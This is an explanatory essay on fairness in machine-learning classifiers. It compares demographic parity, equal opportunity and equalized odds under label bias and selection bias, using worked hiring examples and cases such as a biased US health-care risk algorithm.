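# Matching bias mitigation methods to types of data bias by the fairness measure each one optimises

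## Bias in data, fairness measures and the proposal to match them

A classifier is a program that learns from examples how to sort cases into categories. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, employers to screen applications, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and tax offices to choose whom to audit. Each example is a record of a past case, with facts about a person and a label that gives the outcome, such as "hired" or "not hired". A training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the labels from the facts, and the organisation then applies the rule to people whose outcome is not yet known.

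If the past decisions were unjust or badly recorded, a rule that reproduces them faithfully repeats the injustice. Researchers have published hundreds of methods for correcting this, known as bias mitigation methods. Most of them start from a fairness measure, a number that compares how a classifier treats two groups of people, and try to bring it closer to zero. It is much less clear which method suits which data. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) proposes grouping the methods by the measure they optimise and choosing among them by the kind of bias that distorted the data.

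### What the measures compare

The sensitive attribute, A, is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, race or nationality. A is 0 for the disadvantaged group and 1 for the advantaged group. Y is the recorded label, with Y = 1 as the favourable one, and X is the features, meaning everything else in a person's record. Ŷ is the classifier's prediction.

Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable prediction at the same rate:

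P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The difference between the two sides is the parity gap. Equal opportunity restricts the comparison to people whose label is favourable, and requires that the classifier find them equally often in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Equalized odds requires this and also an equal rate of false positives, that is, of favourable predictions for people whose label is unfavourable:

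P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

Suppose a firm holds records on 100 men and 100 women who applied for a job, and the records mark 60 of the men and 30 of the women as suitable. A classifier that reproduces these labels exactly satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, since it accepts everyone marked suitable and rejects everyone else. It fails demographic parity because its acceptance rate is 30 percentage points higher for men than for women.

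This conflict is general. A group's rate of favourable predictions equals t·p + f·(1 − p), where p is the share of the group with a favourable label, t is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate. Equalized odds makes t and f the same for both groups. If p differs between the groups, their rates of favourable predictions can then be equal only when t = f, which means the prediction carries no information about the label. Whoever builds the classifier therefore has to choose a measure and justify the choice.

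The measures also depend on different parts of the data. Equal opportunity and equalized odds both contain Y, so errors in the recorded labels affect them directly. Demographic parity does not contain Y, but it depends on who is in the dataset. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, Favier and colleagues compute the parity gap as the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities of the favourable label, with each average taken over the group's recorded members. Removing some people from the records can change these averages even if the classifier stays the same.

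### Label bias and selection bias

Favier and colleagues describe biased data as coming from a fair distribution that some biasing process has distorted. The fair distribution, P(Y, X, A), holds the labels, features and groups as they would be without distortion, and nobody observes it. The available data come from the distorted distribution, P_D(Y, X, A).

Under label bias, some of the recorded labels are wrong. Each label has a chance of being flipped that depends on the person's group and true label. The people in the data and their features stay the same. In the invented firm, perhaps 60 of the 100 women were actually suitable, the same share as among the men, but the process flipped half of those 60 labels, leaving 30 women marked as suitable.

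Under selection bias, the labels are right but some people are missing from the data. As with flipped labels, each person's chance of being affected depends on their group and true label. Suppose two in three suitable women are missing. The records then hold 20 suitable and 40 unsuitable women, so the rate of suitable women is one in three. If you compare only the rates for men and women, this dataset looks much like the one with flipped labels, even though its labels are right.

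A commercial algorithm used in American health care is a real example of label bias. Hospitals used it to find patients for high-risk care management, programmes that give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The industry estimates that such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores, inputs and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score and referred those above the 55th to their doctor, who decided whether to enrol them.

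The developers wanted to predict who would need care, but they trained the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost. Sicker people cost more on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm therefore ranked Black patients too low. At the 97th percentile of its risk scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic enrolment with sicker Black patients below it, until the marginal patients were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

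The developers had left race out of the algorithm's inputs, but the disparity arose anyway. The algorithm also passed a fairness check based on cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. An auditor with only the cost data would have found almost nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues could see the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which gave them a second, better label. When they trained new models on different labels, the Black share of the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% for a model that predicted total cost to 26.7% for one that predicted active chronic conditions.

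Favier and colleagues give the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the *toeslagenaffaire*, as a possible example of selection bias. By their account, the Dutch tax administration used a system to select benefit recipients for audits, and thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud and had to return the money they had received. The system's model treated people of non-Dutch nationality as a higher risk, and the affair disproportionately affected them. The training data was a register called the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, which they say relied heavily on denunciations and tips from citizens. They find it plausible that Dutch citizens reported a foreigner more readily than a compatriot for the same offence. The register would then over-represent fraudulent foreigners and omit fraudulent Dutch residents.

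They do not measure whether this happened. The same tips could also have caused label bias, if officials recorded innocent people as fraudsters because someone had denounced them. Telling the two apart would require knowing how the register was created.

Both definitions assume that the probability of bias affecting a record depends only on the group and the true label, not on the features. Favier and colleagues adopt this strong simplification to make the mathematics tractable. In a follow-up, *How to be Fair? A Discussion and Future Perspectives* (2024), Favier and Calders call it unrealistic and give counterexamples. An applicant with a foreign-sounding name may be rejected more often than a compatriot with a common one. Police who over-patrol Black neighbourhoods gather more data on the residents there than on Black people in mostly White areas. Favier and Calders suggest allowing the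 features a limited effect, for instance by requiring that P(B | X, A, Y) never exceed e^ε · P(B | A, Y), where B marks a record affected by the bias and ε is small.

The simplifying assumption that bias depends only on group and label also implies that bias moves one group relative to the other but normally keeps the order within each group. Favier and Calders (2024) question this in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, using the example of a screening model that unfairly prefers men. If one man writes his CV in the first person and another in the third, the model prefers the second man because the word "he" reveals his sex. The bias then harms the first man relative to the second, and no adjustment between the sexes will repair that harm.

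### Accuracy on the records and accuracy on the fair distribution

Most work on fair classification treats a fairness measure as a constraint. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, describes the usual set-up as maximising accuracy subject to a limit on the differences between groups. Such a constraint can never raise the maximum accuracy and often lowers it. In the invented firm, closing the parity gap by accepting 30 more women adds 30 decisions that contradict the records, and accuracy drops from 100% to 85%. Much of the literature takes this fairness-accuracy trade-off for granted.

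Favier and colleagues call this view the legal constraint framework, because early researchers thought of the measures as rules that a law might enforce. They add that legal scholars doubt whether the legal definition of discrimination has a strict mathematical interpretation. In their alternative, the Fair World Framework, the classifier still has to learn from biased data but is judged by its accuracy on the fair distribution. Meeting a fairness measure is at most a means to that accuracy.

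With that aim, the trade-off can disappear. The table covers the version of the firm in which 60 women were suitable and the records mislabel 30 of them. It compares a classifier that copies the records with three others that each accept 30 more women.

| Classifier | Parity gap | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 30 points | 100% | 85% |
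| Adds the 30 mislabelled women | 0 | 85% | 100% |
| Adds 30 of the 70 rejected women at random | 0 | 85% | about 83% |
| Adds 30 women who are truly unsuitable | 0 | 85% | 70% |

Removing the parity gap lowers accuracy by 15 points when measured on the records, but the classifier that adds the mislabelled women gains 15 points on the true labels. All three classifiers with no parity gap look the same on the records, yet two of them do worse on the true labels than the classifier that copied the bias. Favier and colleagues likewise argue that an intervention on the health algorithm has to change the labels of the right patients, or it may lead further away from the fair distribution.

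In their follow-up, Favier and Calders argue that the usual way of talking about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy contradicts itself. Someone who applies a fairness method presumably believes that the data are biased. Biased data are a poor way to judge a classifier, so a loss of accuracy on them is not evidence of a real loss. I find this convincing only for people who believe their data are biased.

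For someone who thinks the labels are right but wants parity as a matter of policy, enforcing it does reduce accuracy. Favier and Calders concede that equal rates after an intervention are not enough to tell whether it removed a bias or added a different one.

*ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, suggests that the reversal also happens outside invented examples. It includes a dataset on school performance with both biased and unbiased labels. Methods trained on the biased labels traded accuracy for fairness when tested on biased labels, but improved on both when tested on the unbiased ones.

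Since nobody observes the fair distribution, a fairness measure is still useful as a clue to it. Favier and Calders compare a penalty for unfairness to a prior, an initial preference for the kind of classifier that would be right if the fair distribution had a certain shape. They illustrate this with the chance that a person obtains a PhD, given how many languages they speak and whether they are religious. All six combinations are equally common. The recorded chances equal the fair ones for non-religious people but fall below them for religious people, because in the example academia is biased against religion and many religious people never apply.

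| Languages spoken | Non-religious, fair and recorded | Religious, fair | Religious, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 4% | 3% | 2% |

A rule that selects everyone with a recorded chance of at least 2% excludes religious people with two languages, whose fair chance is 3%, but selects non-religious people with two languages, whose fair chance is only 2%. If the threshold is lowered to 1% for religious people, the rule selects exactly the same people as a 2% threshold on the fair chances, but applying it requires the sensitive attribute. Equal selection rates still do not guarantee a correct rule, nor does a correct rule guarantee equal selection rates. For example, a 3% threshold on the fair chances would select one non-religious combination and two religious ones. It would therefore fail demographic parity, even though the fair chances average 7/3%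 in both groups.

### Two assumptions about the fair distribution

To use the framework, one has to assume something about the distribution that nobody can see. Favier and colleagues study two assumptions. Under equal base rates, the true label is independent of the group:

Y ⫫ A

The groups may still differ in their features. In their example, men might like football more and women volleyball, and yet equally many of each could be sports enthusiasts. Under conditional independence, the group says nothing more about the true label once the other features are known:

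Y ⫫ A | X

Under conditional independence, two job candidates with the same experience have the same chance of being suitable, whatever their race. The groups can still have different overall rates, as long as the features account for the difference. Neither conditional independence nor equal base rates implies the other. The PhD example satisfies equal base rates but violates conditional independence, because among people with two languages, the fair chance is 3% for religious people and 2% for non-religious people.

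The choice of measure matters most when a feature differs between the groups. If fewer women than men in the data hold an engineering degree, conditional independence allows a smaller share of women than men to be suitable, but equal base rates does not.

Favier and colleagues call conditional independence "We're All Equal", but Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) had already used that name for a different idea in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the qualities on which a decision ought to rest, such as an applicant's ability (the construct space), what someone can measure, such as test scores (the observed space), and the outcomes (the decision space). They describe two worldviews. "What you see is what you get" holds that the measurements reflect the underlying qualities almost without distortion. "We're all equal" holds that the groups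 have almost the same distribution of those qualities, so large differences in the measurements come from the measurement process. This second view can also be held as a norm, according to which the groups may differ, but for reasons outside people's control that the decision should ignore.

Friedler and colleagues prove that their version supports demographic parity and similar rules. If the groups start close together in the qualities that matter, and a rule gives them close to the same distribution of outcomes, the process as a whole has not widened the gap between them. If the groups actually differ in those qualities, the guarantee fails, and the same rule gives members of the better-performing group worse decisions than less skilled members of the other group receive.

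Friedler's "we're all equal" is related to equal base rates but goes further, since it covers all the relevant qualities and not just the label. Conditional independence takes the recorded features at face value, which is risky under Friedler's assumption. A reader who confuses conditional independence with "we're all equal" could enforce equal rates based on an assumption that permits unequal ones.

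### Sorting methods by measure instead of by stage

Two kinds of bias and two assumptions make four combinations. For each, Favier and colleagues ask what the biased data would look like, and whether a method that optimises the matching measure on those data can recover the fair distribution. The answer depends on the combination. They prove that with equal base rates and selection bias, even the fair distribution generally shows a parity gap on the biased data. A practitioner would therefore start from beliefs about how the data became biased and what a fair world looks like, and then choose a method. Favier and colleagues think such beliefs are easier to form than a preference among formulas. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives similar advice based on experiments, and recommends profiling the biases in a dataset to guide the choice of intervention. Strong label bias,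 for example, would be a reason to repair the labels.

Researchers usually classify bias mitigation methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing methods change the training data, in-processing methods change the training itself, and post-processing methods adjust a trained model or its predictions. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, surveyed 341 publications and counted 123 that used pre-processing, 212 that used in-processing and 56 that used post-processing, with some publications under more than one heading. This classification is useful, for example, to an engineer who has bought a finished model, cannot retrain it, and needs to know which methods work on predictions alone.

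But the stage at which a method intervenes does not determine which measure it optimises. Fairlearn's *Mitigations* lists the measures that each of the toolkit's algorithms supports. One post-processing algorithm can enforce demographic parity, equalized odds or equal true positive rates, depending on the setting. The adversarial method, which intervenes during training, supports two of the same measures. Sorting methods by measure therefore requires looking at their settings as well as the algorithms. According to Fairlearn, reducing a measure close to zero does not make the results fair.

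Documentation does not always supply the information the proposal needs. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked the online documentation of 20 methods from popular toolkits. They could find or deduce the stage at which each method intervenes for all 20, but they found no definition of fairness for three, including reweighing, one of the best-known methods.

Kamiran and Calders devised reweighing, which weights each training example so that group and label are independent in the weighted data. The weight is P(A)·P(Y) / P(A, Y), where A is the person's group and Y is their label. In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) give an example with ten candidates for promotion in a fire department. Five of the seven White candidates and one of the three Hispanic candidates were promoted. The promoted Hispanic candidate gets a weight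 of 0.3 × 0.6 / 0.1 = 1.8, and each promoted White candidate gets 0.84. Among those not promoted, each Hispanic candidate gets 0.6 and each White candidate gets 1.4. Both groups then have a promotion rate of 60% in the weighted data.

Saini and colleagues then tested how much the success of such weights depends on the measure. They compared reweighing with equal weights and with weights evolved by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters sets of weights and keeps those with the best mix of accuracy and fairness. They used eleven datasets and random forests, which combine many decision trees. When the algorithm optimised accuracy and demographic parity, the evolved weights beat both reweighing and equal weights on ten datasets. They did so on only two when it optimised accuracy and a measure of differences in false negative rates, which is related to equal opportunity. When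 the area under the ROC curve replaced accuracy as the measure of predictive performance, the evolved weights did best on seven datasets with demographic parity and on five with the false negative measure.

Part of the explanation is that the demographic parity gap can shrink without helping the worse-off group. Saini and colleagues give a toy example with two people in group A and four in group B. At first the classifier accepts nobody from A and three people from B. After reweighting, it accepts only one person from B and still nobody from A. The parity gap shrinks from 75 to 25 percentage points and accuracy stays at four out of six, but one of the two newly rejected people had a favourable label.

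These results support one half of the proposal, that the measure a method optimises is a good guide to how the method will behave. They do not test the other half, that methods can be matched to types of bias, because Saini and colleagues scored every model on the labels in the datasets and did not vary the bias. In *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) added controlled amounts of label and selection bias to real datasets with little discrimination, and found that the type of bias influences how well a method works. Other characteristics of the dataset also mattered, so the type of bias alone may not be enough to choose a method.

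## One population under label bias and under selection bias

A small hypothetical population can illustrate the difference between label bias and selection bias. 400 people apply for a job, 200 from group 0, the disadvantaged group, and 200 from group 1. Everyone sits a test, and the only recorded feature is whether they scored low or high. In each group, 100 people score low, of whom 20 are truly suitable for the job, and 100 score high, of whom 80 are truly suitable.

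This invented population satisfies both assumptions that Favier and colleagues study. Half of each group is suitable, so the base rates are equal. In either group, a low scorer has a 20% chance of being suitable and a high scorer an 80% chance, so conditional independence also holds. A model that learned this distribution would predict 0.2 for every low scorer and 0.8 for every high scorer. This is the fair model that a good method should recover.

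Now suppose a bias affects half of the suitable people in group 0 and nobody else. The records mark these 50 people as unsuitable under label bias and leave them out under selection bias.

| Suitable people in group 0 | Low scorers | High scorers | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| In truth | 20 of 100 (0.20) | 80 of 100 (0.80) | 100 of 200 (0.50) |
| In the records, label bias | 10 of 100 (0.10) | 40 of 100 (0.40) | 50 of 200 (0.25) |
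| In the records, selection bias | 10 of 90 (0.11) | 40 of 60 (0.67) | 50 of 150 (0.33) |

Both biased datasets show the same 50 suitable people in group 0. They differ only in the other 50, who are recorded as unsuitable under label bias and are missing under selection bias. This example follows the theory of Favier and Calders in assuming that a learner has enough data to reproduce the recorded distribution exactly. Without mitigation, the learner will predict the shares in the table for group 0 and the true shares, 0.2 and 0.8, for group 1.

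### Half the suitable people have the wrong label

A person can appear as suitable in the records for two reasons: either the person is suitable and the label survived, or the person is unsuitable and the process flipped the label. Write u for the chance that the process flips a favourable label in group a, and v for the chance that it flips an unfavourable one. Then, for people with features x,

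P_D(Y = 1 | x, a) = (1 − u) · P(Y = 1 | x, a) + v · (1 − P(Y = 1 | x, a))

which rearranges to

P_D(Y = 1 | x, a) = v + (1 − u − v) · P(Y = 1 | x, a)

Since u and v depend on the group but not on the features, this equation gives one straight line for each group. In the example, u is one half and v is zero for group 0, so every recorded share in that group is half the true share.

Favier and colleagues prove this linear relation and also show that label bias leaves the distribution of features and groups unchanged. In the example, group 0 still has 100 low scorers and 100 high scorers in the records. Since the parity gap does not use the labels, a model has the same gap on the biased records as on the true population. The fair model averages 0.5 in both groups, so it has no gap, even though the rate of positive recorded labels differs by 25 percentage points between the groups.

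*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* gives this independence from the labels as a reason to use demographic parity in employment, credit and criminal justice, where reliable labels are hard to obtain. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) tested this independence by adding bias to real student records. Under label bias, every model had the same parity gap on the biased test data as on the original data.

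So the fair model passes the test, but so do many bad ones. Each of these models has a parity gap of zero on the records with label bias:

| Model | Group 0, low | Group 0, high | Group 1, low | Group 1, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair model | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Group 0's biased shares for both groups | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
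| Order reversed in group 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Best fit to the records with no gap | 0.225 | 0.525 | 0.075 | 0.675 |

The last row matters most in practice, because a method that enforces parity usually selects the model with the best fit to the recorded labels among those with a small gap. If squared error measures the fit, the best such model adds 0.125 to each recorded share in group 0 and subtracts 0.125 from each one in group 1. Half of the reduction in the gap therefore comes from making group 1's predictions, which were right, too low.

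Favier and colleagues write that under label bias, a model that minimises the parity gap "will indeed approach the fair distribution". Here, the average squared distance from the fair predictions falls from 0.043 for the untreated model to 0.027. But the model stops well short of the fair distribution, and a high scorer from group 0 still gets a lower prediction than one from group 1. The linear relation guarantees only that the fair model remains among the candidates. When base rates are equal, zero parity gap is a necessary but not sufficient condition for the fair model.

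An assumption about the form of the bias can supply the missing information. If you know that the process only relabelled suitable people in group 0 as unsuitable, the fair predictions for that group must be the recorded shares times a single number. Only a factor of 2 brings the group's average up to 0.5, and doubling 0.10 and 0.40 gives exactly 0.2 and 0.8. If the process might also have relabelled some unsuitable people as suitable, other predictions also fit the records and an average of 0.5, up to the extreme of 0 for low scorers and 1 for high scorers.

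A repair method called massaging shows that closing the gap between two groups' recorded rates of favourable labels can mean little. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes the method, which changes labels in the training data. It ranks people by their predicted chance of a favourable label. It then gives favourable labels to the highest-ranked people with unfavourable ones in the disadvantaged group, and unfavourable labels to equally many of the lowest-ranked people with favourable ones in the other group, until the recorded rates are equal.

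On the records with label bias, massaging would swap 25 pairs. The 25 promoted people would all be high scorers, and about 17 of them would be truly suitable. The 25 demoted people would all be truly suitable, since group 1's labels were correct. Parity would hold, but the number of wrong labels would rise from 50 to about 67.

### Half the suitable people are missing

Selection bias leads to a different equation. Let δ be the chance that a suitable person in group a stays in the records, divided by the chance that an unsuitable person does:

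δ = P(kept | Y = 1, a) / P(kept | Y = 0, a)

By Bayes' theorem, the recorded share of people with label y, among those with features x, is

P_D(y | x, a) = P(kept | y, a) · P(y | x, a) / P(kept | x, a)

Write this once for y = 1 and once for y = 0, and divide. The denominator cancels, which leaves

P_D(Y = 1 | x, a) / P_D(Y = 0 | x, a) = δ · P(Y = 1 | x, a) / P(Y = 0 | x, a)

Each side contains the odds, which are the ratio of suitable to unsuitable people. Selection bias therefore multiplies the odds for everyone in a group, and the group's overall odds, by the same constant. In the example, δ is one half for group 0, so the odds fall from 1/4 to 1/8 for low scorers, from 4 to 2 for high scorers, and from 1 to 1/2 for the whole group.

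Favier and colleagues define δ this way when they derive the relation, but they invert the ratio in a later proof. The formula in that proof is correct only with the definition given here.

Statisticians know this relation from other settings. *Sampling Bias Correction for Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) shows that, with two labels, the ratio of their sampling rates is enough to correct a biased sample. In logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds, multiplying the odds by δ adds log δ to the model's constant term and does not change any feature's effect. *Equity-Directed Bootstrapping* (2021) points out that giving each group its own constant term is equivalent to giving each group its own threshold. Favier and colleagues make the same observation about their corrections for both kinds of bias. If a correction preserves the order of predictions within each group, a decision-maker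 could get the same decisions by moving each group's threshold instead.

Up to this point selection bias looks no worse than label bias, since multiplying by δ is as easy to undo as a straight line. The trouble comes from the features. Suitable people are mostly high scorers, so the process removes more high scorers than low ones: 40 compared with 10. Group 0 now has 90 low scorers and 60 high scorers in the records. The fair model's average prediction for them is

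(90 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.8) / 150 = 0.44

The average in group 1 is still 0.5. The fair model, which treats everyone correctly, has a parity gap of 6 percentage points in the biased sample.

The general proof uses Jensen's inequality, a standard result about curves. First solve the odds relation for the true probability. If p is the recorded probability for some combination of features, the true one is

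f(p) = p / (δ + (1 − δ) · p)

When δ is one half, this becomes 2p / (1 + p). It turns the recorded rate of 1/9 for low scorers back into 0.2 and the recorded rate of 2/3 for high scorers back into 0.8. It also turns the whole group's recorded rate of 1/3 back into the true base rate of 0.5.

When δ is below 1, f is concave, so it rises but gradually flattens. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f(p) is then at most the value of f at the average p. Here the average of f(p) is the fair model's average prediction in the biased sample, 0.44, and the value of f at the average p is the true base rate, 0.5. If suitable people are more likely than unsuitable people to stay in the records, δ is above 1, f is convex and the inequality reverses. The two numbers are equal only if δ is 1 or the features carry no information about the label within the group.

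Favier and colleagues derive their main warning from this. Suppose the two groups' true base rates are equal, and selection works against suitable people in one group but favours them or has no effect in the other. Then the fair model's parity gap on the biased data does not shrink to zero, however large the dataset, unless the features are useless for predicting the label in the affected group.

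If selection pushes both groups the same way, the theorem gives no such guarantee in either direction. The fair distribution can then satisfy parity. If half of the suitable people were missing from both groups, for example, the fair model would average 0.44 in each, and the gap would be zero. Favier and Calders therefore go too far in their follow-up when they say that the fair distribution never satisfies parity on data with selection bias.

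How far the fair model is from parity depends on how well the features predict the label. All the cases in the table have a base rate of 50% and half of group 0's suitable people removed, but they differ in how informative the test is.

| True chance of being suitable (low, high) | Fair model's average in group 0's records | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 40%, 60% | 0.493 | 0.7 points |
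| 20%, 80% | 0.440 | 6 points |
| 5%, 95% | 0.365 | 13.5 points |
| 0%, 100% | 0.333 | 16.7 points |

The parity gap becomes a less reliable guide as the test becomes more accurate. In the bottom row, the fair model predicts every label correctly, and its gap equals the difference between the two groups' recorded rates. Weaker selection makes the gap smaller. With the original test, if only one in ten suitable people were missing from group 0, the gap would be just under one point, which a practitioner could reasonably ignore.

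### Closing the gap in the sample

A practitioner who mistakes the 6-point gap for unfairness might add 0.06 to every prediction for group 0. Low scorers would then get 0.26 and high scorers 0.86. The group's average prediction in the records would rise to 0.5, closing the gap. But the firm will apply the model to the whole population, where group 0 has as many high scorers as low scorers, so the group's average would be 0.56. The model would then overestimate every member of group 0 and have a 6-point gap in that group's favour.

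A model that uses the test for group 0 can satisfy parity in the records or in the true population, but not in both. Let L and H be the predictions for low and high scorers in group 0, and m the average prediction in group 1. Parity in the records requires 0.6L + 0.4H = m, because 60% of group 0's remaining members are low scorers. Parity in the true population requires 0.5L + 0.5H = m. Both equations hold only if L = H, which means the model ignores the test for group 0.

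The same happens if the practitioner trains a model on the biased records under a parity constraint instead of adjusting the fair model. The best fit by squared error predicts about 0.21 and 0.76 in group 0, close to the truth, but it reaches parity partly by lowering group 1's predictions to 0.13 and 0.73. In the true population, this model favours group 0 by about 5.5 points.

Whether the error helps or harms the disadvantaged group depends on who is missing from the data. Suppose instead that half of group 0's unsuitable people never applied. Legast and colleagues call a similar process self-selection, and cite research finding that women with lower qualifications are less likely to apply for jobs in male-typed fields than similarly qualified men. Group 0 would then have 60 low scorers and 90 high scorers in the records, and the fair model's predictions for them would average 0.56. If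 a correction meant to protect group 0 closed this gap by lowering the group's predictions, their average in the true population would be 0.44, which would put the group at a disadvantage.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, had earlier shown a similar failure for equal opportunity and equalized odds. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved in the past. When Kallus and Zhou equalised true positive rates among those borrowers, the threshold for the disadvantaged group was always higher than the full population would justify. Past lenders had screened that group more harshly, so its approved members looked unusually creditworthy.

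However, their selection depends on the features, which can distort measurements of equal opportunity. The 400-person example avoids this by removing suitable people at random. A rule that accepts all high scorers therefore accepts 80% of group 0's suitable people both in the records and in truth. If half of group 0's low scorers were missing instead, the same rule would appear to accept 80 out of 90, or 89%. It would appear to favour group 0, and equalising the rates would mean treating that group more strictly.

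### Reweighing on both datasets

Reweighing, Kamiran and Calders's other well-known method, calculates its weights from only the recorded groups and labels, not from a model's predictions. The formula is W(a, y) = P_D(a) · P_D(y) / P_D(a, y). For suitable people in group 0 under selection bias, the weight is (150/350) × (150/350) / (50/350), or about 1.29. The full set of weights is as follows.

| People | Weight, selection bias | Weight, label bias |
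|---|---|---|
| Group 0, recorded as suitable | 1.286 | 1.500 |
| Group 0, recorded as unsuitable | 0.857 | 0.833 |
| Group 1, recorded as suitable | 0.857 | 0.750 |
| Group 1, recorded as unsuitable | 1.143 | 1.250 |

Among group 0's low scorers under selection bias, the 10 suitable people now count as 12.9 and the 80 unsuitable ones as 68.6. The weighted share of suitable people is 12.9 / 81.4, or 0.158. Repeating this for every combination, and for a model trained without the sensitive attribute, gives these predictions:

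| Data and method | Group 0, low | Group 0, high | Group 1, low | Group 1, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair model | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Selection bias, untreated | 0.111 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Selection bias, reweighing | 0.158 | 0.750 | 0.158 | 0.750 |
| Selection bias, attribute dropped | 0.158 | 0.750 | 0.158 | 0.750 |
| Label bias, untreated | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
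| Label bias, reweighing | 0.167 | 0.545 | 0.130 | 0.706 |
| Label bias, attribute dropped | 0.150 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.600 |

Under selection bias, reweighing restores the right pattern, in which people with the same test result get the same prediction whatever their group. This works because selection and reweighing both multiply the odds within a group. Reweighing multiplies them by W(a, 1) / W(a, 0), which equals the odds in the whole dataset divided by the odds in that group. If the true base rates are equal, a group's recorded odds are δ times the true odds, so dividing by them cancels δ. Favier and colleagues conclude that reweighing implicitly assumes a particular case of selection bias.

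The reweighed model's odds are still too low. The whole dataset contains 150 suitable and 200 unsuitable people, so its odds are 0.75, while the true odds are 1. All the model's odds are therefore 0.75 times what they should be. The weights make up for only about 14 of group 0's 50 missing people and reduce the total weight of group 1's suitable people by the same amount. This happens because Kamiran and Calders deliberately kept the overall rate of favourable labels unchanged, since a bank can grant only so many loans and a university has only so many places.

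Reweighing also gets the level of the predictions right when the overall rate in the records matches the true rate. If half of group 1's unsuitable people were also missing, the records would hold 150 suitable and 150 unsuitable people, and reweighing would recover 0.2 and 0.8 exactly. When the two rates differ, the true overall rate must come from another source. Multiplying everyone's odds by a single factor then corrects the predictions.

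Massaging does worse on this dataset. It would swap 15 pairs of labels to equalise the recorded rates, and because every recorded label was correct, this would introduce 30 errors.

Under label bias, reweighing gives the wrong pattern of label probabilities. Among low scorers it favours group 0, with a weighted probability of 0.167 against 0.130 for group 1. Among high scorers it favours group 1, with 0.706 against 0.545 for group 0. The bias changed the probabilities linearly, but reweighing multiplies the odds, which cannot reverse that change for low and high scorers at once. Both groups have a weighted label rate of 37.5%, so comparing those rates does not reveal the problem.

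This does not always lead to wrong decisions. A firm that hires everyone with a prediction of at least 0.5 would hire the high scorers from both groups, as it would with the fair model. With the untreated model, it would have rejected group 0's high scorers. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a similar result, that under certain conditions a related form of reweighting recovers the best classifier from data in which the process has mislabelled some people. But recovering the decisions at one threshold is easier than recovering the probabilities. At a threshold of 0.7, a firm using the reweighed model would hire group 1's high scorers and reject equally qualified people from group 0.

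Weights can also do better if the labelling errors arise differently. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, imagine an assessor who tries to be accurate but is prejudiced. In their model, the recorded label probabilities contain a certain amount of bias but are otherwise as close as possible to the true ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For demographic parity, the bias then multiplies each group's odds of a positive label by a constant.

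Suppose an error of this form still left 50 people in group 0 recorded as suitable. The recorded shares would be about 0.05 for low scorers and 0.45 for high scorers, instead of 0.10 and 0.40. The assessor would overlook three in four suitable low scorers but fewer than half of the suitable high scorers. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on such labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of people count for more than others.

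They also find the weights differently from Kamiran and Calders, by training a model, checking the parity of its predictions, adjusting the weights and training again. Label bias does not change the features, so parity of the predictions is a sound target here. But reaching parity does not correct a wrong assumption about the errors. On the original records with label bias, where some suitable people were mislabelled at random, this procedure would reach parity with predictions of about 0.19 and 0.58 in group 0 and 0.11 and 0.66 in group 1.

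### Leaving out the sensitive attribute

The simplest alternative is to delete the group attribute before training, so that the learner pools everyone with the same test result. Under selection bias, 30 of 190 low scorers and 120 of 160 high scorers are suitable, so the predicted probabilities are 0.158 and 0.75. These match the reweighed predictions because suitable people have the same mix of test results in each group, and so do unsuitable people. Under label bias, pooling gives 30 out of 200 and 120 out of 200, or 0.15 and 0.60. Both are three quarters of the true probability, so they are too low but in the right ratio, and dropping the attribute works better than reweighing on this dataset.

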